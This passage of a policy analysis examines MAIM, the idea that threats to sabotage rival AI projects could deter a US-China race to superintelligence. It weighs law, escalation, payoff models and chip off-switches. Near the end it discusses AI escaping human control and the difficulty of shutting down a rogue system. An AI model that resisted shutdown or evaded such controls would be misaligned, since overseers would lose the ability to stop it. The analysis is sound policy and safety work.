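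Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking. He expected China to remain far weaker than the United States and to be cautious with its bomb. He thought an attack would do serious political damage, might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and would at best delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of striking the facilities if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Weeks earlier, American intelligence analysts had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year.

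The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state considering an attack on an American or Chinese AI project today would face a far more dangerous opponent. But Johnson's advisers thought they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. They might have chosen differently if they had expected the bomb to let China dominate the world.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that leaders will sometimes accept a risk of nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, many times the limits in the example above. But he had photographs of the missiles, so a false alarm was very unlikely, and he began with a naval blockade instead of the air strikes his military chiefs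 recommended.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop AI development that appears harmless. Leaders have never dealt with a superintelligence and may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think an attack becomes more likely if the rival's leading AI systems are clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. MAIM proposes roughly that red line, but if the systems were recursively improving themselves on existing chips, this might be clear only to the people running them.

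### RAND's case against the threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 13 March 2025) is an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr restates its main objections in a later essay (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

Critics argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This argument is convincing for an attempt to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but less convincing for an attack on one project, whose most important work may depend on a few very large sites.

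Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also use it to block the attack. In that case, the threat would fail against the fastest projects, which are the ones it is most meant to stop.

The critics worry most that governments might believe the threat. Each side would then study the other's research with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This conflicts with the objection that nobody would believe the threat, but both problems could arise at different times. A government might doubt on most days that its rival would attack, and so continue its project, yet fear an attack enough to panic during a crisis.

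Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will offer absolute power or require a desperate response. If he is right, few governments would have a good reason to carry out the threat. But the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026 is some reason to doubt that the steps will stay small.

### Is sabotage aggression or self-defence?

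Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance. In their view, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence is already the aggressor, so a rival that threatens to disrupt the project is defending the balance of power, and sabotage can be a proportionate response.

The argument is strongest against a government that has announced a bid for dominance. It is weaker when the project belongs to a company that says it wants to cure diseases and earn money, or when the attacker is running a similar project. Two states that are both automating AI research could each call the other the aggressor.

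International law offers the attacker little support. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite a test that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not.

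A data centre that might produce a superintelligence next year does not meet Webster's test. A defender of MAIM could argue that the last chance to stop the project is also the last chance to resist the attack that would follow. Some lawyers take account of such a last opportunity, but they still want evidence that the rival intends to attack, not just that it could. In 1981 the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

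Legality varies along the escalation ladder. International law has no general ban on espionage. Sabotage that destroys equipment probably counts as force even if the attacker uses only software, while milder interference may violate the target's sovereignty. A state may sometimes break its own obligations, without using force, to make another state stop breaking the law. This exception doesn't currently cover action against advanced AI projects, because building advanced AI is legal. A treaty that banned an intelligence recursion would therefore give the lower steps of the ladder a much better legal basis. Preventive missile strikes would still need the approval of the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

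International law did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing Iran in 2025, and it might not stop a government that feared for its survival. It would still affect the risks of attacking, because allies might refuse to let the attacker use their bases or airspace, and a state that suffers an armed attack gains the right to respond with force.

### Striking for fear of being struck

Two states can end up fighting even if each would prefer that nobody attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling called the mechanism the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose State A would lose 30 units by striking first, mainly through retaliation, and 80 if State B struck first. If A's strike would prevent B's, A does better to attack once it puts the chance of an attack by B above

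30 / 80 = 37.5%.

A first estimates the chance at 20%, so it waits but places its cyber forces on alert. B notices and does the same. A then raises its estimate to 40% and attacks, although B was only reacting to A's precautions.

This spiral is most dangerous when the first strike disarms the other side, which sabotage of an AI project usually does not do. If A wrecks B's data centres, B still has its missiles and most of its hackers, and can wreck A's data centres in return. A likewise has less reason to strike first if it could respond in kind after being hit. Suppose this ability reduces A's loss from being struck first to 40. A should then strike first only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to attack.

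Cyberattacks weaken this protection, because a state may lose its access to a rival's network when the rival changes its software or goes on alert. A government that has spent years gaining access may feel that it must use it before that happens. Rendall and colleagues add that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

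A race without any policy of sabotage would also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* calls escalation a substantial downside of deterrence but says a race increases that risk too. It also considers eventual escalation quite plausible if a temporary deterrence regime ends before the rivals reduce the threats they pose to each other.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller instead asks how a state could keep others from attacking its AI projects. He groups the options into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance.

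Protection includes hiding sites, hardening them, defending them and building spares. It lowers s, the chance of successful sabotage, in the deterrer's sum. If s falls from 50% to 10%, even a deterrer with an alarm that is 83% reliable can justify an expected cost of only about 8. The RAND study of preventive attack similarly recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Mueller warns that the owner pays most of the cost in advance and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also does less to deter attacks that cost almost nothing to try, such as some cyberattacks. Mueller also counts strikes on an enemy's offensive forces as protection, though between the United States and China these could themselves start a major war.

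Threats of retaliation raise C instead. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its AI projects and make their progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder. The retaliation would probably have to go beyond the attacker's own AI projects, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker AI industry to cripple the leader's.

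Both approaches make a strike less likely on any given day, but they also weaken MAIM, which needs each side to believe that sabotage would work and that the other would dare to attempt it. Governments face the same conflict when deciding where to put data centres. Mueller mentions placing valuable assets near civilians as a way to make escalation, and so retaliation, more believable. MAIM's plan to build data centres far from cities would make escalation less believable and an attack easier to contemplate.

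Reassurance makes it easier for a rival to hold back. As a warning, Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. To reassure a rival, governments could share technology, open projects to outside scrutiny or leave their own AI infrastructure exposed. The last idea comes from MAIM, but Mueller notes that it would be difficult in the United States, where many private companies own a large and partly redundant set of facilities. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

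Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI development, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. An unconditional pledge would contradict MAIM, but one that covered only projects that stay behind the red line would support it by giving the threatened state a reason to stop there.

### Would a published ladder limit the fighting?

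Hendrycks and Khoja propose publishing an escalation ladder so that the target can recognise limited sabotage as a warning. But the attacker can publish only its own steps. The target chooses its response, and it may answer a disabled data centre with an attack on a power grid or a naval base. If a cyberattack meant to stop some chips also cuts off a hospital, the target may not accept that the attack was one of the lower steps. Mueller points out that leaders dislike rigid commitments because they want room to manoeuvre, and that American and Russian leaders have several times failed to carry out explicit threats in the past decade. A government that published a ladder and then failed to carry out a step would make its later threats less believable.

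Some evidence suggests that nuclear powers can keep a fight limited. On 7 May 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan after a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. It called its action "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. By 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, but they agreed to a ceasefire that day. Announcing a limit did not stop the fighting from spreading, but fear of nuclear war may have stopped it soon afterwards.

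The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 also led to only a brief exchange. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within a day or so. But the two countries were at war by March 2026, so keeping one exchange small does not guarantee that the next will stay small.

Repetition is a particular problem for MAIM because sabotage tends to delay projects rather than end them. Suppose each act of sabotage has an independent 5% chance of starting a fight that neither side can contain. After ten such acts, the chance that at least one has done so is

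1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Experience might reduce the risk if the two sides learned to read each other's signals, but growing fear of losing the race could increase it. Rendall and colleagues also expect military AI to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which would make it harder to use an escalation ladder that depends on pausing between steps.

Mueller is more optimistic about the largest wars. He argues that leaders seldom knowingly take huge risks, and that wars between great powers should remain the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which look safer but can escalate.

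### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, or to have said which AI projects it would treat as an act of war. They could have made such threats privately, since only the rival has to hear them. But their public conduct gives little sign that they accept MAIM's logic.

American leaders mostly speak of winning. President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and insists that the United States leads China and will keep leading. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, openly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, although under MAIM such an announcement might invite sabotage. Export controls on advanced chips are the closest the United States has come to obstructing Chinese AI. They restrict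 what China can buy, but they don't threaten an attack if China crosses a particular line.

According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr says most reports on how Chinese officials think describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. According to these reports, Chinese experts do not expect China to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. A government that thinks this way has little reason to risk war over an American data centre, and American officials have little reason to think it would.

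These attitudes could change quickly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another set of RAND exercises, in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, through which officials would normally question a doubtful alarm. The dialogue on superintelligence that Bessent described in November 2026 lets the two governments discuss such fears, but its announced agenda does not mention sabotage.

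## Would the threatened loss outweigh the prize?

A threat lacks potency when the threatened loss is too small compared with the expected gain. A government may then go ahead with an AI project even if it believes its rival would attack it. A large enough threat can also fail if the government doesn't weigh losses against gains, or can't control the companies that build its AI.

### The deterred state's sum

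Holding back makes sense for a state when racing is worth less than restraint:

(1 − q × s) × G − q × C < R

- G is the value of completing the project.
- q is the chance that the rival detects the project and acts in time.
- s is the chance that this action stops the project.
- C is any added punishment, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets. (In the deterrer's sum in the previous section, C stood for the attacker's own expected cost of escalation.)
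- R is the value of holding back.

If the rival acts with probability q and its sabotage then succeeds with probability s, the project survives with probability 1 − q × s. The rival also imposes a punishment of C whenever it acts, even if the sabotage fails, so the state expects to lose a further q × C.

Suppose G is 100, R is 20, q is 0.6, s is 0.5 and C is 10. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.6 × 10 = 64, more than three times as much as holding back, so deterrence fails. If the rival cannot improve its spying or its sabotage, it can deter racing only by raising C above about 83, which changes the threat from denial to severe punishment. The table shows this case and four ways of changing it.

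| Case | G | R | q | s | C | Value of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sabotage | 100 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 64 | Fails |
| Weak sabotage, severe punishment | 100 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 90 | 16 | Deters |
| Reliable detection and sabotage | 100 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | Deters |
| Weak sabotage, risk of disaster | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | Deters |
| Weak sabotage, safe restraint | 100 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 64 | Deters |

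In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis reached a similar view of the first two cases without using numbers. He considered delay too weak a threat, so he thought MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks on non-AI targets or even general hostilities, which would be much more dangerous than denial.

Punishment could also be economic. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage lists tariffs, limits on financial transactions, visa bans and full trade embargoes as penalties for states that break agreed AI safety standards, and says they would work best if many countries imposed them together. These penalties are less likely than missile strikes to start a war. But a government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and dominant within a year or two might not worry much about an embargo.

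The table also assumes that successful sabotage ends the project, but most of the evidence suggests that it only causes delay. If finishing a year late is still worth 80, the value of racing in the first case rises from 64 to 88. In a close contest, though, a year's delay could let the rival finish first and leave the state with almost nothing. Sabotage that only delays a project therefore deters a state with a close competitor much more than one that is far ahead. This is a problem for MAIM, whose main purpose is to restrain a leader that is pulling away.

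### Is giving up as bad as being stopped?

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses no more by being sabotaged than by giving up. If they are right, R is no higher than the value of a failed attempt, which the sum sets at zero, and even reliable sabotage fails to deter. In the third row of the table, racing is worth 10, which is less than 20 but more than zero, so the state would still have reason to race.

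Added costs can make racing less valuable without deterring it, which limits the force of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that cost and delay are useful in themselves. If the state in the first case has to spend 30 on protecting its project, the value of racing falls from 64 to 34, but the state still does better by racing.

Their stronger answer is a proposal to tie threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods would keep its AI industry and could still improve its models, though more slowly. The two losses that Rehman and colleagues compare are therefore equal only if the red line requires a complete halt. Delaney makes the related point that the United States could achieve most of its objectives in a world where both it and China remained important powers.

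Drawing the red line early, at chip plants or data centres, therefore raises q but lowers R, while drawing it late, at automated research, does the reverse.

### How large is the prize?

The value of G depends mainly on whether finishing first would let a state dominate everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney describe the extreme case, in which the leader could attack even a nuclear-armed opponent without fearing retaliation. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage.

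In his later essay, Delaney describes how the first state to automate its AI research might gain supremacy, since he sees room for enormous improvements in both chips and algorithms. That state could interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built up its economy, its industry and finally its armed forces. He stresses that supremacy depends on the gap in capability, so the United States would not automatically gain it by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

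James Fearon, writing in the Kreps collection, thinks the prize is much smaller, because AGI would leave nuclear powers as vulnerable to one another as they are now. He draws on Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which argued that nuclear weapons transformed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

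Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength usually decide the outcome. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one. AGI might give its owner far more wealth and far better military forces, but on this view the owner could not safely invade China or the United States, or force either to give way on anything vital.

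Fearon's doubts about a disarming first strike rest on the limits of prediction and testing. A general can choose a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no machine could predict the choice before the order went out. An attacker trying to disarm an opponent would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test under real conditions. If the strike needed only 1,000 steps to succeed, each with an independent 99.9% chance, it would work about 37% of the time.

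The argument is persuasive about conquest, but Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AGI might still win marginal territory or have the upper hand in conventional war for a while. A state whose nuclear forces began to look vulnerable would also need time to rebuild them, and he expects rebuilding to be expensive and possibly dangerous. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own account.

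Fearon also argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the rational response would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power. Supporters of a race must therefore assume that AGI would be powerful enough to dominate rivals but not so powerful that the government that owned it would endanger its own citizens.

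### Would a lead last?

A state could also finish first and fail to stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* imagines AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a country at level 29 could probably still resist it. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that anyone could open such a wide gap:

- Extra data and computing power may bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead.
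- No leading company can currently stop a capable state from stealing its models.
- Rivals that expected to fall behind could sabotage the leader.
- A very rapid acceleration would increase the risk of losing control, and a state that loses control of its AI has no advantage to use.

The paper does not treat these reasons as conclusive. Better algorithms could produce a large lead if each advance made the next one easier, and AI might help companies protect their models. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, who expects that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes this easier to imagine, but it does not show that one country could keep the lead to itself.

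Other analysts think the idea of a finish line is mistaken. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no clear endpoint, and that countries will gain most by spreading AI through their schools, factories and armed forces. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly describes the competition as a marathon to spread the technology. In a later paper, RAND adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead if it were somewhat better at withstanding accidents and disruption. All three arguments imply a lower G, and also a higher R because a state that comes second can still do well.

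A huge prize makes the threat behind MAIM easier to believe, but it also gives the targeted state much more reason to ignore that threat. If the prize is small, few states need deterring and few would risk carrying out the threat.

### When the prize might be a disaster

The risk of losing control of a superintelligence affects the two sides differently. Suppose completing the project has an 80% chance of bringing the full prize of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster valued at −300. G is then

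0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

With the same weak sabotage as in the first case, racing is worth only 8, so the state holds back. Without any threat, racing would be worth 20, the same as restraint, so even a small threat makes restraint the better choice. The rival also has more reason to act, since the disaster would probably reach it too. MAIM therefore works best when both governments fear losing control.

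This fear deters a state only if its own restraint makes a disaster less likely. A government that expects its rival to continue an equally dangerous project will face much of the risk whatever it does. It may also believe that its own laboratories are more careful, and so that holding back would make the world less safe. Governments could also disagree about the risk. If a government puts it at 5% instead of 20%, G is 80, racing is worth 50 and the weak threat does not deter it.

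### RAND's two models of the race

In the sum, the rival's behaviour is fixed, but each state's best choice depends on what the other does. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models that choice with game theory. In the model, two identical countries choose at the same time between cautious and accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first.

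The first country gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount B from using the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a loss K on both, through accidents, misuse or conflict. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays only if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > K.

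The left side is the gain from improving the odds of coming first. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so this gain is 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a small shared loss and a large one.

| Shared loss | Own choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | Cautious | 60 | 30 |
| K = 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| K = 30 | Cautious | 60 | 10 |
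| K = 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the shared loss is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether or not its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by being cautious. When the loss is 30, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country does best by copying the other. Joint caution is then stable, but so is joint acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same.

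Abraham and colleagues then model the choice as repeating until AGI arrives. Caution becomes easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if cautious development yields greater benefits in the meantime. In the example with a loss of 10, suppose each country commits to one approach until the end. If there is a 90% chance that a round passes without AGI, joint caution has to yield at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is only 20%, it has to yield at least 40 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is when MAIM depends on it most. It is also unclear why caution would yield more in the meantime, since faster development usually brings better products sooner.

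Repeated play also helps because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works only if countries can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues recommend verification.

The model contains no sabotage, but adding it shows how MAIM is meant to work. Suppose a country that accelerates also expects to lose T through its rival's sabotage. With a shared loss of 10, joint caution is stable if T is above 10. If T is above 20, caution is the better choice even against a rival that accelerates, so neither country has to trust the other. Sabotage can change the result even if the shared danger is modest, because it falls mainly on the country that accelerates, while a disaster harms everyone.

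A second RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), does include sabotage, and its result is less encouraging. The United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

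Root's result resembles the tabletop exercises in which both sides kept attacking each other's projects. It gives some support to the prediction that states would turn to sabotage, but MAIM succeeds only if the threat of sabotage makes the attacks unnecessary. Repeated play can help restraint in one of the two models and makes matters worse in the other, so governments should be wary of relying on either for a forecast. In both models, however, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile.

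Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the danger is already large enough to outweigh the prize. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power must also expect that racing to build it would risk war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the others to do so.

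*Against racing to AGI* supports this with a set of payoff tables. Its version of the pro-race view gives a state 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival does. The paper then lowers the value of a two-sided race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. Racing is now no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, 1 instead of 0. A government that fears its rival will race would therefore race too. Holding back is clearly better against a cautious rival only if mutual restraint is worth a little more than 3, perhaps through the benefits of cooperation that the paper goes on to describe.

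### What makes holding back safe

Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes that stopping will save them. Likewise, a state gains little by stopping at the red line if its rival may still attack or overtake it, so assurance that the rival will do neither raises R.

Suppose holding back is worth 50 if the rival also holds back, and −50 if the rival secretly builds superintelligence. If the state sees a 30% chance of the second outcome, then

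R = 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20,

the figure used in the first case. If the chance rises to 50%, R falls to zero. The risk of mistaken sabotage lowers R further, because a state that expects attacks even when it complies gains less by complying.

Assurance can take the place of punishment. In the first case, with R at 20, the rival had to threaten a punishment of more than 83. If R rises to 50, a punishment of about 34 is enough, and if R is above 64, the original punishment of 10 is enough. A deterrer reluctant to threaten a wider war therefore has good reason to make restraint more attractive.

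Mutual deterrence could provide some of this assurance without trust, because a state that can detect and stop its rival's secret project has less to fear from holding back. Suppose it thinks the rival has a 50% chance of cheating. With weak detection and sabotage (q = 0.6, s = 0.5), a cheating rival succeeds 70% of the time, so the state faces a 35% chance of the bad outcome and R is 15. If q and s are both 0.9, the chance of the bad outcome falls below 10% and R rises to about 40. Better monitoring therefore makes restraint safer as well as making racing less promising.

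Promises are harder to rely on. Delaney doubts that anything the United States promised before gaining a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards, when other countries would have lost their usual means of pressure. He suggests that the United States could train its AI systems never to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a new system without this safeguard. The safeguard might hold even if American leaders changed their minds, but China would need some way to confirm that it was real, and those leaders might refuse to restrict themselves so tightly.

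Delaney also notes that a country with an advantage large enough to guarantee victory might still suffer heavy losses. If China kept a few usable nuclear weapons, the United States could win a confrontation but lose some of its cities. It might therefore prefer to trade with China and let its own economy grow. This gives China some protection even if American promises are worthless.

The state of a country's nuclear forces should therefore affect how safe it feels holding back on AI. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries confident in their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. The same confidence could make it easier to tolerate a rival's lead in AI. A country that doubted its ability to strike back would have more reason to race and to sabotage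 a rival that was racing.

### Do governments weigh costs this way?

Abecassis notes that states are often risk-averse, which could make a threat more effective than a comparison of average payoffs implies. Suppose q is 0.9, s is 0.8 and there is no added punishment. Racing then has a 28% chance of winning 100, so it is worth 28 on average, compared with a certain 20 for holding back. But a cautious government may value a prize of 100 at less than five times a certain 20. If it values outcomes by their square roots, the prize is worth 10 and the certain 20 is worth about 4.5. A 28% chance of the prize is then worth only 2.8, so the government holds back.

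Fear can have the opposite effect, because a government that sees restraint as slow defeat may accept a gamble it would normally refuse. Desperation drove many of the aggressors in RAND's study of deterrence since 1945. Delaney warns that American hawks might also reject a sensible settlement because it looked like submission, although a president could avoid this by saying that the country had slowed down for its own safety.

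Leaders also act on their own estimate of the prize, which may be wrong. Horowitz writes that people tend to expect too much of a technology early on and may trust it too little after it has improved. His subject is the military use of AI, but the pattern could apply to superintelligence. If so, G would look largest when the evidence about it was weakest. In the Kreps collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that faster and more open development might be safer because rivals would sooner agree about what the technology can do. Brundage, in the same volume, replies in effect that speed makes companies cut corners. Openness would help governments agree about G whichever of them is right about speed.

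### Companies with sums of their own

Private companies build most of the leading American models, and they wouldn't bear all the costs a foreign government could impose on the country. Suppose the threatened punishment is 90, as in the second row of the table, but only 10 of it would fall on the company running the project. The government values racing at 16 and wants the project to stop. If the company values success and restraint as the government does, it still values racing at 64 and wants to continue. Deterrence then depends on whether the government can make the company stop.

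Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies. This is a reasonable simplification once a government has decided to intervene, since it could restrict investment, chips or the use of data centres. But companies also race against each other. The report mentions that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. A company that stopped because of a Chinese threat could lose its customers to an American competitor that didn't, so a government would have to restrain all the competing companies at once.

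Abecassis points out that officials might never compare the costs and benefits of racing, because they would never formally choose to race. When private companies do the work, a government can move towards superintelligence by doing nothing, while stopping requires a deliberate and unpopular decision. Officials may let the companies carry on because they fear any interference would ruin the country's chance of winning.

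An attack could change this. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role in AI development if China begins to sabotage it. That would make the United States more responsive to later threats, but only after at least one attack.

### How China sees the prize

The available evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not value being first as highly as MAIM assumes. *Against racing to AGI* cites 2025 research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public statements nor the known pattern of investment showed China racing to AGI. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts also see long-term advantages in open-source models, which may be less powerful but can spread around the world. Because this evidence comes from statements by officials and experts and from visible spending, it might not reveal a secret programme or a private change of mind among the top leaders.

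Karl Mueller, in the Kreps collection, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Spying would then be a priority, and sabotage could be counterproductive because it would damage the research China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

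If China thinks this way, it needs little deterring, because its own G is low and its R is high. But it is also unlikely to deter the United States, which would expect China to spy on its projects rather than sabotage them. Neither country's threat would then do much to deter the other, even though both had the means to attack.

This view depends on China being able to follow closely. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it stole the best American models, because it could run far fewer copies of them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would be less confident that coming second was safe, and so would have more reason both to race and to threaten sabotage.

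## Which redesigns would meet the conditions that fail?

Some analysts would keep the threat to stop a rival's AI project but make forbidden work easier to detect or halt. Others would drop the threat and try to make a rival's progress less frightening. These approaches can conflict. For example, burying a data centre would undermine a regime that relies on sabotage but strengthen one that relies on resilience.

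### An earlier red line

Proposals to limit AI by force predate MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis, who opens his essay for MIRI with this proposal, writes that it assumes outsiders can observe some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent AI smarter than humans. He doubts that fully automated research meets this condition, so he would draw the line at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute.

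An earlier line would help with the first four conditions for deterrence. A chip plant or a giant data centre is easy to describe, hard to hide and slow to replace. A state could not easily build superintelligence without crossing the line, as long as the line also covered the chips it already owned. If a first attack caused only a delay, the deterring state would probably still have time to negotiate or attack again.

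But an earlier line would make holding back less attractive. In the previous section's example, reliable detection and sabotage reduced the value of racing to 10, while holding back was worth 20. Suppose an earlier line deprives the state of new medicines and economic growth, so that holding back is worth only 5. The state then does better by racing, even if detection and sabotage usually work. To make holding back the better choice again, the promises of shared benefits that Abecassis suggests studying would have to make up for more than a third of the 15 lost.

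Another difficulty is that Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a Chinese threat against chip production would largely be a threat against Taiwan, which the United States already tries to protect. The United States could mistake a sincere warning about AI for preparation for an invasion, and China could use AI as a pretext for one. Drawing the line only at data centres would avoid this problem, but it would let states stockpile chips and install them quickly later.

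Washington and Beijing would both have to stop a build-out they are encouraging, and chip makers and cloud companies would lose much of their growth. Neither government has accepted such a limit. American export controls restrict China's supply of chips but leave American companies free to buy as many as they can, so the controls contribute to the race more than they limit it.

### From sabotage to a shared off-switch

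Hendrycks and his co-authors want MAIM to move from spying to verification and from sabotage to jointly held off-switches. Verification would help a deterrer see when a rival had crossed the line. An off-switch would make the deterrer more able to act, because a government that could halt a rival's chips with a coded signal would not need missiles or secret access to the rival's networks. It would also make the deterrer more willing to act, because using a power that the rival had agreed to would be much less likely to start a war. One possible design is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new permission code.

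A great deal depends on who could press the switch:

- If both governments had to agree, they could stop an AI that had escaped human control, but a cheating state would refuse to press.
- If each government could stop the other's chips alone, it could stop a cheat, but it might also act on a slight suspicion or to win a trade dispute.
- If each could press alone but pressing halted both countries' projects, a government would pay for its own mistakes.

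The deterrer's calculation from the section on escalation shows the difference. Suppose the switch always works and stopping a real bid for superintelligence would avert a harm of 100. If a government loses only 2 by pressing the switch, it should press whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 2%. If pressing also halts its own projects and it loses 40, it should wait until the chance is above 40%. A trailing state might lose only 10 and would press at any chance above 10%, so the leader would probably object that even the symmetrical switch favoured its rival.

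Each government would also need the power to stop a data centre within its own borders. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. They might not be able to find the hardware, and backup generators could keep it running. In two recent cases, on-site power kept data centres working after they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. The paper adds that current policy proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to do it. A switch inside the chips would avoid some of these problems, but it would require new hardware and new laws.

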